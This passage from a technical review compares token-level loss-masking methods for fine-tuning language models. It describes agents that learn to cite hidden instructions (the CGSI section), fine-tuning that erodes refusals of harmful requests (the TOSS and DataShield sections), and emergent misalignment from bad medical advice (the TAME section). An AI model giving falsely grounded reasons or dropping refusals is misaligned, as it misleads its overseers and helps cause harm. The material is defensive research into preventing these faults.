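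The two masked groups overlap and together cover about 27% of the tokens. Step 4 encourages the model to stay uncertain at those positions and penalises it for moving away from the original model.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 3,000 worked solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning on 43,000 other problems. On four sets of competition problems, they measured pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B model scored 43.1 on pass@1 with EKSFT and 39.1 with standard fine-tuning. On pass@32 it scored 71.8 with EKSFT and 70.4 with standard fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, EKSFT led by 51.1 to 48.3 on pass@1 and by 78.3 to 72.7 on pass@32. With the 4B model, EKSFT's lead on pass@1 was smaller, at 0.7 points before reinforcement learning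 and 1.6 after, but its lead on pass@32 was over five points at both stages. Three of the four sets appear to have only 30 problems each, so one more solved problem adds 3.3 points to the pass@32 score on that set.

The benefit of EKSFT seems to need both the mask and the two terms in step 4. With the mask alone, the 4B model averaged 39.4 on pass@1 and 62.5 on pass@32, both below standard fine-tuning (41.0 and 63.3). The 8B model with the mask alone did better than standard fine-tuning on pass@1 but worse on pass@32. Applying the terms to every token, with no mask, also did worse than full EKSFT.

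The random-mask control in Liu and colleagues is hard to interpret because it masked 10% of the tokens, not 27%, and applied the extra terms at randomly chosen positions. With this control, the 4B model scored 35.0 on one year's contest, against 46.3 with standard fine-tuning. Losing a tenth of the targets should not lower the score that much, so the extra terms may have caused most of the drop. It is also unclear which denominator the loss used. The paper's equation divides by the number of kept tokens, but its pseudocode divides by the number of masked tokens, which would make the ordinary loss count about 2.75 times as much relative to the extra terms.

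### Five tokens under four rules

Suppose a training response reads "Hence x equals 4." and that each word, as well as the full stop, is one token. Partway through training, the model's predictions are as follows:

- It finds twenty openings equally likely, and "Hence" is one of them.
- It gives "x" 95%.
- It gives "equals" 2% and the sign "=" the other 98%.
- It is split evenly between "4" and another number.
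- It gives the full stop 70% and a line break 30%. Before training, it gave the full stop only 10%.

The other four predictions have not changed since training began. In the table, "push" is the length of the gradient over all the logits and can't exceed 1.41. For TALR, only the ratios between weights matter.

| Target | Probability | Loss | Push | Perplexity mask | TALR | EAFT | EKSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
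| Hence | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| x | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 1 |
| equals | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1.39 | 0 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 1 |
| full stop | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

With five tokens, EKSFT masks one for entropy ("Hence") and one for divergence (the full stop). It leaves "equals" at full weight, although that token has the largest push in the response and the other three rules almost remove it. Only EAFT keeps "Hence".

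The perplexity mask and TALR treat the full stop differently because they use probabilities from different times. The mask excludes it because the original model gave it a probability of 0.10. TALR gives it a fairly high weight because its probability is now 0.70 under the model in training. *PriFT* (2026) compares the two ways of computing weights and reports that weights from the frozen pretrained model consistently give better results than weights from the model in training. It measures performance after fine-tuning, though, so the finding may not apply to forgetting.

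### Whether the rules really disagree

Liu and colleagues argue that uncertain positions produce larger gradients than confident ones, and Diao and colleagues argue the reverse. The example shows that both can be right, because they compare uncertain tokens like "Hence" with different kinds of confident token. Liu and colleagues consider tokens like "x", which the model confidently gets right, while Diao and colleagues consider tokens like "equals", which it confidently gets wrong.

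However, the gradient for "equals" (1.39) is only modestly larger than the gradient for "Hence" (0.97), which does not justify giving them weights of 0.03 and 1. The case for EAFT therefore rests on the further claim that learning "equals" overwrites an established preference for "=", while the model had no strong preference about how to begin before learning "Hence". That is plausible, but the size of the gradient can't establish it.

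On "equals", EKSFT and EAFT differ mostly in timing. EAFT restrains the model from the start, while EKSFT masks the token only after the model has moved some way from the original. If training raised the probability of "equals" from 0.02 to 0.50, the token's KL divergence from the original model would reach 1.27, above the full stop's 1.03, and EKSFT would start to mask it.

EAFT and EKSFT treat "Hence" differently largely because their aims differ. A model that learned this token perfectly would open every solution the same way. It might lose no knowledge, which EAFT is meant to protect, but still produce less varied attempts in reinforcement learning, which EKSFT is meant to prevent. The published results don't show whether one rule could serve both purposes. Diao and colleagues did not report pass@32 or follow their training with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested tool use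 after training on tool use but did not measure forgetting on unrelated tasks.

The perplexity mask and EAFT have the same aim but treat "Hence" in opposite ways. An experiment could settle the disagreement by splitting the tokens that the perplexity mask covers into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and masking each group in a separate run, with random masks of the same size for comparison. If EAFT's explanation is right, masking the low-entropy group should prevent most of the forgetting.

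The rules that protect confident predictions have a more basic limitation in masked repair, where a confident prediction may be the fault to correct. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that EAFT is unsuitable for replacing outdated facts, because it suppresses the updates that would replace them. It would also protect a fault that the model commits confidently, since every corrective target would count as a conflict. The perplexity mask and TALR would remove or weaken most of the correction too. None of these rules identifies harmful content, to which a model may assign quite a high probability.

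### Comparison with a smaller learning rate

Lowering the learning rate can reduce the damage from large updates on unlikely tokens. Lin and colleagues trained models on clinical calculations and on a shopping task, judging how well a product matches a search. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the models usually kept much more of their ability in mathematics, coding and instruction-following than at higher rates, and did about as well on the target task. They note that many studies reporting severe forgetting used rates five or twenty times as high.

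Their theoretical analysis gives a reason to expect both this result and its limits. For a fixed improvement Δ on the target task, they derive an upper bound on the general loss of the form

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the size of a step. A smaller step shrinks only the second term. Both k₁ and k₂ grow with the size of the updates from hard tokens, so reducing those updates could lower the bound further. The bound rests on several assumptions, and a lower bound on damage is not guaranteed to mean less damage. But it fits one other observation: when the shopping data contained only labels and no written reasoning, and so fewer hard tokens, the models tolerated a rate of 0.000005.

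At the low learning rate, TALR preserved more general ability than standard training but scored lower on the target task. Averaged over three models on the clinical task, TALR scored 50.1 on the target and 71.7 on general tests, while standard training scored 53.4 and 69.2. The trade was worse for Qwen3-4B, which lost six points on the target for less than half a point of general ability. Lin and colleagues recommend lowering the learning rate first and adding TALR when the developer wants to favour general ability more.

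Wu and colleagues also tried several learning rates. With Llama 3 8B on the Python exercises, standard training at 0.00002 lost 34.7% on the other tests. At 0.0000001 it lost 1.6% and gained 1.3% on the exercises, so lowering the learning rate alone removed about 95% of the forgetting. At the higher rate, the perplexity mask still did slightly better than this, gaining 3.2% on the exercises and 0.2% elsewhere, and its results varied less across learning rates. Its lead over tuned standard training was two or three points, compared with 35 in the headline comparison. Wu and colleagues measured forgetting under standard training at only two rates, and it might have done best at a rate between them.

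A separate comparison suggests that the perplexity mask helps by changing the direction of the update as well as shrinking it. Wu and colleagues used weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, to produce an unmasked run whose LoRA changed the weights about as much as the masked run's did. The unmasked model lost 11.2% on the other tests, while the masked one gained 1.9%. A light KL penalty did nearly as well as the mask.

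The EAFT and EKSFT experiments used a single learning rate, 0.00001, for all fine-tuning methods. That is ten times the low rate that worked well for Lin and colleagues. The EAFT runs made ten passes over the data, and the EKSFT runs made eight. Both methods may well beat a tuned baseline, but nobody has published the comparison.

### Training on another model's outputs

A set of experiments from 2026 found that forgetting was neither hard to undo nor worse when the training text had higher perplexity. Both would be expected if unlikely tokens caused forgetting by overwriting abilities. The researchers used LoRA to train several student models on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and instruction-following, but some became much worse at mathematics problems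 that need long reasoning, even when they imitated a stronger model.

The student's perplexity on the training answers correlated only weakly with the loss. Training on another model's lists of three-digit numbers did much less damage than training on its chat answers, although the numbers had higher perplexity.

The loss was also shallow, since the students had evidently kept the underlying ability. A little further training on chat answers that the student had written before it imitated the other model usually restored most of its mathematical performance, even though these answers were unrelated to the tests. Starting a solution with some of the original model's own text helped too. In another run, the researchers labelled part of the training data as one mode and part as another, and the damage appeared only when the prompt named the mode that contained the other model's answers.

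The researchers tentatively suggest that a student picks up an unfamiliar style of reasoning and reasons badly in it. This would explain why the number lists were harmless, since they contain no reasoning to imitate. It also fits the finding that models forget less when they train on their own answers, which are already in a familiar style.

Token masks could work even if this explanation is correct. In a response by another author, the target tokens to which a model assigns low probability often reflect style, such as "Hence" instead of another opening or "equals" instead of "=". Masking them may stop the model from adopting that style. High perplexity would then be a useful sign of foreign style within a text without being the cause of the harm, and a text of random numbers could have high perplexity but do little damage.

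The style explanation is probably incomplete. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, which also used another model's answers, GLM4-9B's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 70.2 to 57.3 after standard training and to 60.8 with EAFT. The drop may reflect a deeper loss, or the model may have been answering in a format it handled badly. The recovery experiment could distinguish the two. A developer would fine-tune one copy of a model with a token mask and another without, then give both the same short course of training on the original model's own answers. If the unmasked copy caught up, the mask would have prevented only a shallow, reversible change. Any remaining gap would be evidence that the mask had protected something deeper.

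## Removing the loss on tokens that teach unwanted behaviour

A model's probabilities show which tokens it finds hard, but not which ones would teach it something harmful. To withhold one particular lesson, a developer needs a score tied to that lesson. Three methods from 2026, called CGSI, TOSS and TAME, each provide such a score, and all three follow roughly the same steps:

1. Name the unwanted lesson as something that testers can measure in a trained model's output.
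2. Score each token or sentence in the training responses for its contribution to that lesson.
3. Set a threshold, which can be a fixed share of the tokens or a cut-off tuned on labelled examples.
4. Mask the loss on everything above the threshold, leaving the text in place as context.
5. Train from the clean model, since a mask cannot remove a lesson already learned.
6. Test for the unwanted behaviour and for the wanted skill, and compare the results with an unmasked run and a random mask.

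The second step is the hardest, and its difficulty depends on whether the unwanted behaviour appears in the training text. A sentence that cites a missing guide is an instance of the fault, so a person or a classifier can identify it. The tokens that teach emergent misalignment are much harder to locate, because bad medical advice can teach it without containing any sentence about AIs ruling over humans.

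### Sentences that cite missing guidance

Developers can give an AI agent a "skill", which is a set of instructions added to its prompt for a certain kind of task. To avoid loading the skill every time, they can collect the agent's successful attempts with the skill in the prompt, then fine-tune the same model on those attempts with the skill removed. The model learns the strategy, but it also learns to cite instructions it cannot see. For example, an agent solving a puzzle with the skill may write that it needs to create a file "according to the task guidance", and fine-tuning then teaches the model to write this when its prompt contains no such guidance. This makes the agent harder to oversee, because its stated reasons are partly false.

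Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, measured the problem with two Qwen3.5 models on household tasks, online shopping and grid puzzles. Between 18% and 75% of the successful attempts contained a reference that had no support once the skill was removed. After training on these attempts, the models made unsupported references in 12% to 46% of test runs. Asking the agent not to mention the skill while it produced the training data raised the share of household attempts with such references from 39% to 52%, and some of the new references were to the prohibition itself.

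CGSI uses a small classifier to score whole sentences. A large model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, labels the classifier's training data by auditing the text with and without access to the skill. A sentence counts as faulty if its reference is supported only when the skill is available. Human reviewers agreed that 255 of the 260 flagged passages they checked were faulty.

The classifier uses two kinds of evidence. One is the gap

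Δₜ = log p(yₜ | prompt with skill) − log p(yₜ | prompt without skill)

If the model gives the word "guidance" a probability of 0.40 with the skill and 0.02 without it, the gap is 3.0. CGSI averages the gap over the sentence and also over the four consecutive tokens where it is largest, so that a short phrase like "according to the skill" stands out in a long sentence. But a skill also makes good plans more likely, so "I should check the container" can have a large gap without citing anything. For this reason, the classifier also receives the model's internal representation of the sentence, which reflects what the sentence is about. On the grid puzzles, a classifier that used only the gaps was wrong about more than nine in ten of the sentences it flagged.

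Liu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each task and model, using examples held back from the classifier's training. They aimed for about 80% precision (the share of flagged sentences that are faulty) and 80% recall (the share of faulty sentences that the classifier flags). For the smaller model on grid puzzles they couldn't get both, so they favoured recall and accepted that nearly half of the masked sentences would be harmless. This removed few useful tokens, because the masks covered at most 1.21% of the target tokens for that model. They kept the agent's actions and end-of-turn markers as targets and still divided the loss by the full token count.

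The classifier works much better than a simpler list of trigger words such as "guide" and "instruction". On the smaller model's shopping data, the classifier scored 85.7 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, while the list scored 5.6.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks each model completed and the percentage of test runs with at least one unsupported reference. All the training runs updated every weight.

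| Task and model | Success, unmasked | Success, masked | Success, rewritten | References, unmasked | References, masked | References, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 4B | 83.9 | 85.0 | 85.4 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Shopping, 4B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 37.4 | 46.0 | 3.4 | 13.2 |
| Puzzles, 4B | 13.25 | 16.75 | 9.75 | 15.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Household, 9B | 82.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 33.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
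| Shopping, 9B | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Puzzles, 9B | 27.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 37.25 | 10.25 | 6.0 |

Masking reduced unsupported references by 72.5 to 94.6%, with no statistically significant changes in success. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the random-mask control gave a clear result. On the shopping task with the 4B model, masking 893 randomly chosen sentences, the same number that the classifier chose, left unsupported references in 49.4% of runs, slightly more than with no mask. Only 5 of the random sentences were faulty, compared with 705 of the classifier's.

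Liu and colleagues also tried reducing the loss on flagged sentences instead of removing it. Each token kept at least a quarter of its loss, and more if its gap was small. This left more references than full masking in every setting they report. On the shopping task with the 4B model, the figures were 28.4% with reduced loss and 3.4% with full masking.

Two remedies without a mask worked less well. When the skill stayed in the prompt during training, references appeared in at most 2.2% of runs, but success was 3.8 to 8.0 points lower than when the skill was removed. Reinforcement learning after unmasked fine-tuning improved success but reduced the rate of references only to 69 to 86% of its earlier level, as expected, since the reward depended only on completing the task.

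### Masking compared with rewriting

The rewritten runs in the table used the same flagged sentences, but a large model replaced each faulty passage with one that holds without the skill. Each replacement had to pass a new audit and a coherence check. Rewriting gives the model being trained a corrected passage to learn from, and later turns follow that passage. Masking only removes the loss on the faulty sentence, which stays in the context and can still influence what the model learns.

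Rewriting should therefore do better than masking, but the results are mixed. It left fewer references than masking on the puzzles with the 9B model and on household tasks with the 4B model. On the shopping task with the 4B model, it left almost four times as many as masking. The 4B model also solved 39 of 400 puzzles after rewriting, compared with 67 after masking.

Some references in the shopping result name a strategy that only the skill contained, while others make an explicit claim about instructions, such as "The instructions say". Unmasked training produced explicit claims in 16.8% of runs. Masking lowered this to 2.4%, but rewriting lowered it only to 13.0%, so rewriting mostly removed the strategy names. Perhaps the model kept the habit of citing because the rewritten sentences still cited something, although it was now something visible. The result may also be an accident of one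 run, because when the large model itself chose which sentences to correct, rewriting left references in only 4.6% of runs and masking left them in 6.4%.

Masking is much cheaper than rewriting. Auditing and rewriting all 2,281 puzzle attempts by the 9B model cost $1,378 in fees for the large model. Using the classifier to choose the sentences reduced this to $165, and masking them cost nothing further. The labels for training the classifier cost $464, but developers can reuse the classifier on later data. Masking is the sensible first choice when a faulty sentence adds nothing to the task, as with a citation. Rewriting is more attractive when the model should produce different text there, because masking cannot teach it what to write.

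### Tokens that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can undo the training that teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests. Harmful examples in the new data cause some of this damage, but ordinary examples can cause it too. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original model and of a deliberately harmful one. The largest shifts towards the harmful model came in the first few tokens of a response, where it either opens with a refusal such as "I cannot" or starts to comply.

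This suggests masking the first five tokens of every response. Li and colleagues tried it, and the model became safer but did worse on ordinary tasks. In a response to a multiple-choice question, for example, those five tokens may contain the answer. Some later tokens had also shifted towards the harmful model, so a mask based on position would miss them.

Their method, TOSS, trains two reference models from the original one. The harmful reference learns from harmful requests with harmful answers, and the useful reference learns from good examples of the wanted task. Each response token then gets the score

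S = log p(token | harmful reference) − log p(token | useful reference)

Suppose a response opens with "Sure", and the harmful reference gives that token a probability of 0.60 while the useful reference gives it 0.10. The token's score is 1.8. A token with a probability of 0.30 under both references scores 0, and a task-specific word with 0.40 under the harmful reference and 0.80 under the useful one scores −0.7. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and masks the highest-scoring 10%. Masking a tenth of each response separately worked much worse, because harmful responses contain many high-scoring tokens and many ordinary responses contain almost none.

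Both references are necessary. The mask improved safety with only the harmful reference but removed tokens that the task needed, while using only the useful reference improved task performance but not safety.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones. They compared TOSS with SEAL, an earlier method that ranks whole examples and discards the worst. The win rates in the table are the percentage of the time GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to that of a model trained without any mask or filter, so 50 means no difference. The harmful requests come from HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 categories of harm. TOSS-Pro is a version of TOSS that improves the harmful reference model by adding high-scoring training examples to its data and training it again.

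| Method | Win rate, harmful requests | Win rate, ordinary tasks | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask or filter | 50.0 | 50.0 | 87.0 |
| Random 10% of tokens | 65.0 | 48.0 | 82.7 |
| SEAL | 68.8 | 57.4 | 73.9 |
| TOSS | 87.5 | 68.4 | 54.5 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8 | 68.9 | 43.6 |

TOSS did better than SEAL on both safety and the task, but a model can win nearly nine in ten comparisons and still answer more than half of the harmful requests (last column). The true share may be somewhat lower, because Li and colleagues counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as an answer. That rule can miss unusual refusals, such as one in which the TOSS model addressed the user as a small child and suggested playing a game.

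SEAL may have done worse partly because every method discarded only a tenth of the data. About a fifth of the examples were harmful, so SEAL could remove at most half of them. Li and colleagues report that TOSS stayed ahead at every ratio they tried. They also averaged the TOSS scores over each response and discarded the worst-scoring responses, but this worked substantially less well than masking tokens. This comparison is better evidence for selecting tokens instead of whole responses, because both methods used the same token scores.

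The mask also protected other abilities. The original model scored 47.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Training without a mask lowered the score to 15.9, while SEAL lowered it only to 42.1 and TOSS to 45.8. When the training data was school mathematics, again mixed with harmful examples, the TOSS model solved 63.0% of the test problems, compared with 60.6% with SEAL and 58.6% with no filter.

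On data without explicitly harmful examples, TOSS was no safer than SEAL on the HEx-PHI requests, with a win rate of 55.8 against 55.6. It still did better on a second safety test (57.6 against 51.8) and on ordinary tasks (60.6 against 52.4). *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which promotes a competing method, reports worse results for TOSS on four other models trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. TOSS reduced the success rate of HEx-PHI attacks on Phi-3 Medium from 62.0% to 39.5%, but it made no difference on Gemma 2 27B and raised the rate on Qwen3-4B (from 32.1% to 38.2%) and Gemma 3 12B (from 24.2% to 33.6%). A random mask also raised the rate on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, so the TOSS scores may account for only part of the increase.

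*DataShield* divides responses into short stretches of text and scores them with three models, which need not include the one being trained. Using stretches of text avoids a problem with reusing token masks across models, which is that one model may treat "malware" as a single token and another as "mal" and "ware". After a harmful phrase, a model's internal representation can continue to look harmful through several harmless words, so the method scores how much the risk rises at each token instead of the level of risk. On Phi-3 Medium and Qwen3-4B, masking the highest-scoring stretches reduced the attack success rate to 11.2% and 10.1%, respectively.

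### Tokens behind emergent misalignment

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, start from a model that has already become misaligned. Other researchers had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on thousands of medical questions with fluent but wrong answers, and had released the result. Because a LoRA is an addition to the original weights, it can be switched on by degrees:

weights(λ) = original weights + λ × LoRA change

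The model is the original at λ = 0 and the misaligned one at λ = 1. A token's attribution score is its log-probability at λ = 1 minus its log-probability at λ = 0. If training raised the probability of "completely" from 0.05 to 0.60, that token scores 2.5. If it raised "insulin" from 0.90 to 0.95, that token scores 0.05. The calculation requires a forward pass over the data with each version of the model, but no gradients.

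As a check, Masud and Parvez computed the change between λ = 0 and λ = 0.25, divided by 0.25. This approximates how well the token's gradient lines up with the full weight change. The two scores ranked tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.81.

Among 409,330 response tokens, the top 5% accounted for 32% of the total increase and the top 10% for half. The highest-scoring tokens included few medical terms but many words that express unwarranted certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly", "safe" and "unnecessary". Masud and Parvez suggest that emergent misalignment may depend less on the false content than on how confidently the answers state it.

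This interpretation is uncertain. Tokens to which the original model assigned low probability have more room to rise, and scores did correlate with unlikeliness (0.68). Among about equally unlikely tokens, the certainty words were still over-represented in Llama, but mostly not in a Qwen model with the same kind of training. The word list is also broad, including "no", "not", "should" and "all".

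To test the scores, Masud and Parvez trained a new student model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, on the same answers with the top 40% of tokens masked. The smaller model uses the same tokenizer, so the same mask could be used unchanged. They repeated this using a 7B Qwen2.5 model to produce the scores and a 1.5B model as the student. Each student answered eight non-medical questions 100 times, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

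| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama 1B (%) | Misaligned answers, Qwen 1.5B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No mask | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Random 40% masked | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Top 40% masked | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The number of misaligned answers out of 800 fell from 69 to 3 in Llama and from 36 to 1 in Qwen. The random mask removed the same number of tokens and changed little, which suggests that the drop depended on which tokens were removed. The loss was divided by the number of kept tokens, so each kept token counted two thirds more than without a mask, but this was true of both masks.

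However, masking tokens at random removes less loss than masking the same number of high-scoring tokens, because high-scoring tokens tend to be unlikely. A fairer control would mask tokens that are just as unlikely but have low scores, which Masud and Parvez leave to future work. Their study also covers only one domain and uses very small students. It has one training run per condition, so the confidence intervals account for variation in the sampled answers and questions but not between training runs.

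### Whether the masked student learned the task

Removing enough of the loss will always prevent a student model from learning unwanted behaviour, because eventually it learns nothing at all. Masud and Parvez therefore measured perplexity on 200 held-out flawed answers. With the top mask, perplexity roughly doubled in Llama, from 6.3 to 12.5, and rose from 5.8 to 14.4 in Qwen.

They argue that perplexity rose mainly on the words the mask was meant to exclude. In Llama, it rose from 7.1 to 29.4 on the certainty words, but only from 3.9 to 5.4 on medical terms. On this reading, the student learned the medical content without the overconfident manner.

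The figures also fit the possibility that the masked student learned little. Medical terms had low scores because the harmful fine-tune had barely changed their probabilities, so an untrained student would predict them almost as well as a trained one. The untrained student's perplexity would show how much the masked student had learned, but Masud and Parvez don't report it. On every measure they report for both, the masked student resembles the untrained one. Its answers to the eight questions scored 87.4 for coherence, compared with 87.9 before training and 73.8 after training without a mask.

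The score measures how much the fine-tune learned a token, not how much harm the token did. Fine-tuning on harmless answers would raise the probabilities of the tokens in those answers, so the formula would give them high scores too. It would probably also give high scores to much of the insecure code that users had requested for teaching, even though training on that code did not cause broad misalignment.

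A more direct test would be to ask the masked student medical questions and grade its answers. The training data would also include a skill worth keeping, such as correct medical facts in an overconfident style. If the student learned the facts and stayed aligned, the mask would have blocked the unwanted behaviour without blocking the skill. All the advice in the existing experiment was bad, so the mask had little of value to preserve.

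### What each method needs beforehand

| Method | Needed before masking | Share of targets masked | Loss divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGSI | Prompts with and without the skill, and audited sentences for training a classifier | 0.08 to 1.21% (4B model) | All target tokens |
| TOSS | Harmful examples, good task examples and two reference models trained on them | 10% | All response tokens |
| TAME | A finished harmful fine-tune on the same kind of data | 40% | Kept tokens only |

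CGSI needs the most labelling but gives the most specific score. For each task, Liu and colleagues set aside about 680 examples to develop the classifier and had a large model label the sentences in them. This labelling is possible because an auditor can decide whether a given reference has support. The gap requires two versions of the prompt, so it would not apply to a fault that didn't come from removed instructions.

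TOSS needs a good enough harmful reference. With Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues tried references trained on 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples. The win rate on harmful requests fell from about 70 to 56 and then to 44, so a mask from the weakest reference was worse than no mask. Two rounds of TOSS-Pro brought all three to about 74. The examples may not need to cover every kind of harm. TOSS still did well when they left privacy violations out of the reference's data but included them in the training set. However, their safety score combined all 11 categories, so it doesn't show how the model handled privacy.

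TAME needs no labels, but someone must first train a model and notice that it is misaligned. A developer who knows this much about a dataset could discard it, so masking is worthwhile only if the same examples also teach something useful.

Scores may also work less well on a different model. Li and colleagues reused the Llama 3 8B mask on two smaller models with the same tokenizer, and win rates on harmful requests fell from 88 to between 67 and 70. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment and found that the most influential training examples differed between models, and that filtering worked best with scores from the model being trained.

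### Why an incomplete mask may fail

No score finds every harmful token, and the consequences of missing some vary widely. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. They used gradients to estimate how strongly each example had pushed the model towards those answers. When they removed the most influential fifth of the examples and retrained, the rate fell only to about 40%. Training on a random 5% of the examples, fewer than 300, was enough to reach the full rate. A filter that caught 90% of this data would miss 590 examples, twice as many.

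Removing the fifth of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference either. These experiments removed whole examples, but tokens could be redundant in the same way if many of them train the same behaviour.

CGSI succeeded despite missing up to 30% of the faulty sentences. One likely reason is that its training data contained plenty of good alternatives. Consider a point in a response where the training text sometimes continues with the fault and otherwise with something acceptable. Let f be the share of faulty continuations and r the share of those that the mask catches. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the fault a probability of

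q = f(1 − r) / (f(1 − r) + 1 − f)

If half the continuations are faulty and the mask catches 90% of them, q is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If all of them are faulty, f is 1 and q is 100% unless the mask catches every one. There are no correct continuations to offset the faulty ones it misses, so the mask only slows the learning. Real training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and the model generalises between contexts, so the formula indicates the pattern but does not predict exact results.

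In the shopping data for the 4B model, the classifier flagged about 1.2% of the sentences, so clean sentences far outnumbered faulty ones. When f is small, q is roughly proportional to the share of faults that the mask misses, so the reduction in the fault should roughly equal the classifier's recall. In four of CGSI's six settings, the two were within three percentage points of each other. On the puzzles with the 9B model, for example, recall was 70% and references fell by 72.5%. In the other two settings, they differed by 10 and 15 points, in opposite directions. The formula also explains why reducing the loss did worse than removing it, because giving every faulty sentence a quarter of its usual weight has the same effect on q as missing a quarter of them.

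Neither the career-advice data nor the medical data used for TAME had good answers to compete with the bad ones. TAME's mask may have worked on the medical data because it covered as much as 40% of the tokens. Masud and Parvez call this a deliberately strong choice and have not tested smaller masks. If tokens are as redundant as examples seem to be, masking only the top-scoring 10% of tokens could leave most of the misalignment in place, even though they account for half of the total score.

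## What a model still learns from masked text

Even a mask that covers every harmful token leaves those tokens in the input, and the model uses them as context while it learns to predict the text that follows. Training can therefore change how the model uses masked text, which is only sometimes intended.

### How a masked token affects training

Suppose a training sentence is "Ana's badge number is 4417, which opens the lab", and the developer masks "4417" (treated here as one token). The model still takes the number as input, and its layers turn it into an internal representation, a list of values at that position. The model predicts the comma directly from this representation and uses it again, through attention, to predict "which", "opens" and the rest. Each of these predictions has a loss, whose gradient flows back through the representation to the weights that produced it.

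If h is the representation at the masked position and θ stands for the weights, the gradient along this path is

Σ (∂ℓᵢ/∂h) × (∂h/∂θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on token i and the sum covers the unmasked tokens after the masked one. The masked token's own loss is absent, so no term directly trains the model to write "4417" after "is". The remaining terms train the model to use the number when predicting its continuation. Some models also use the same vector to read a token and to score it as a possible output, so learning to read "4417" differently can slightly change how likely the model is to write it.

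If the masked text comes at the very end of a sequence, nothing follows it and the sum is zero. Masking then has the same effect as cutting the text off. Anywhere else, masking differs from deleting the number and from stopping later tokens from attending to it:

| Change to "4417" | Does training teach the model to write it? | Do later predictions use it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Mask its loss | No | Yes |
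| Delete it | No | No |
| Block attention to it | Yes | Only the comma's |

Deleting the number leaves a broken sentence, "Ana's badge number is, which opens the lab", and the model trains on that. A placeholder such as "[redacted]" keeps the grammar, but the model will learn to write it unless the loss on it is masked. Blocking attention to the number doesn't remove the loss on it. The model can also still use the number to predict the comma, because it makes that prediction from the number's own position. Deletion is simpler than keeping the number in the text and removing all its influence, which would require blocking attention to it from every later token and masking the loss on both the number and the comma.

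### Recognising text without writing it

A model that moderates comments has to recognise abuse, although nobody wants it to write any. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a method for such cases, called SLUNG. Ordinary tokens keep the usual loss of −log p, and high-risk tokens get one of two replacements:

- masked: 0
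- unlikelihood: −log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood loss is 0.69 if the model gives a high-risk token a probability of 50%, and 0.01 if it gives 1%. The loss has the same form as the corrective loss in the two-weight model, so it lowers the probability the model gives to the text, while the mask only stops training from raising that probability.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested SLUNG in continued pretraining, which resumes a model's general training on large amounts of text. They trained OLMo 1B, an open model whose original data had been filtered for toxicity, on 4 billion tokens. About 5% of these came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored each Reddit sentence, and the masked version removed the loss on 115 million of the 212 million Reddit tokens. The unlikelihood version penalised only the 34 million most clearly toxic tokens, because penalising doubtful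 ones slightly harmed the model.

The researchers measured generation by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and automatically scoring the toxicity of the results. They measured understanding by training a simple linear classifier on the model's internal representations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Both versions of SLUNG led to better classification and less toxic output than ordinary training on the same toxic text. The original OLMo's output was the least toxic, but it did worst on classification.

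Another run that deleted the suspect sentences and kept the harmless ones didn't improve classification at all, so the gain from masking must have come from reading the masked sentences. The gain persisted after later fine-tuning on 150,000 instruction examples. However, a linear classifier only shows that the representations contain information about toxicity, and a model may not use that information when it replies. The masked model's own output also became more toxic as the researchers increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens, though much less so than with ordinary training.

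The unlikelihood loss made the model worse at predicting harmless text from the same source. Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit documents was 17.91 with this loss, 17.14 with the mask and 17.19 with deletion.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors. They trained it on answers without the questions, masking or penalising only the authors' names, and then asked it the questions.

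| Training | Answers containing an author's name (%) | Fully correct (%) | Some correct information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| Names masked | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| Names penalised | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

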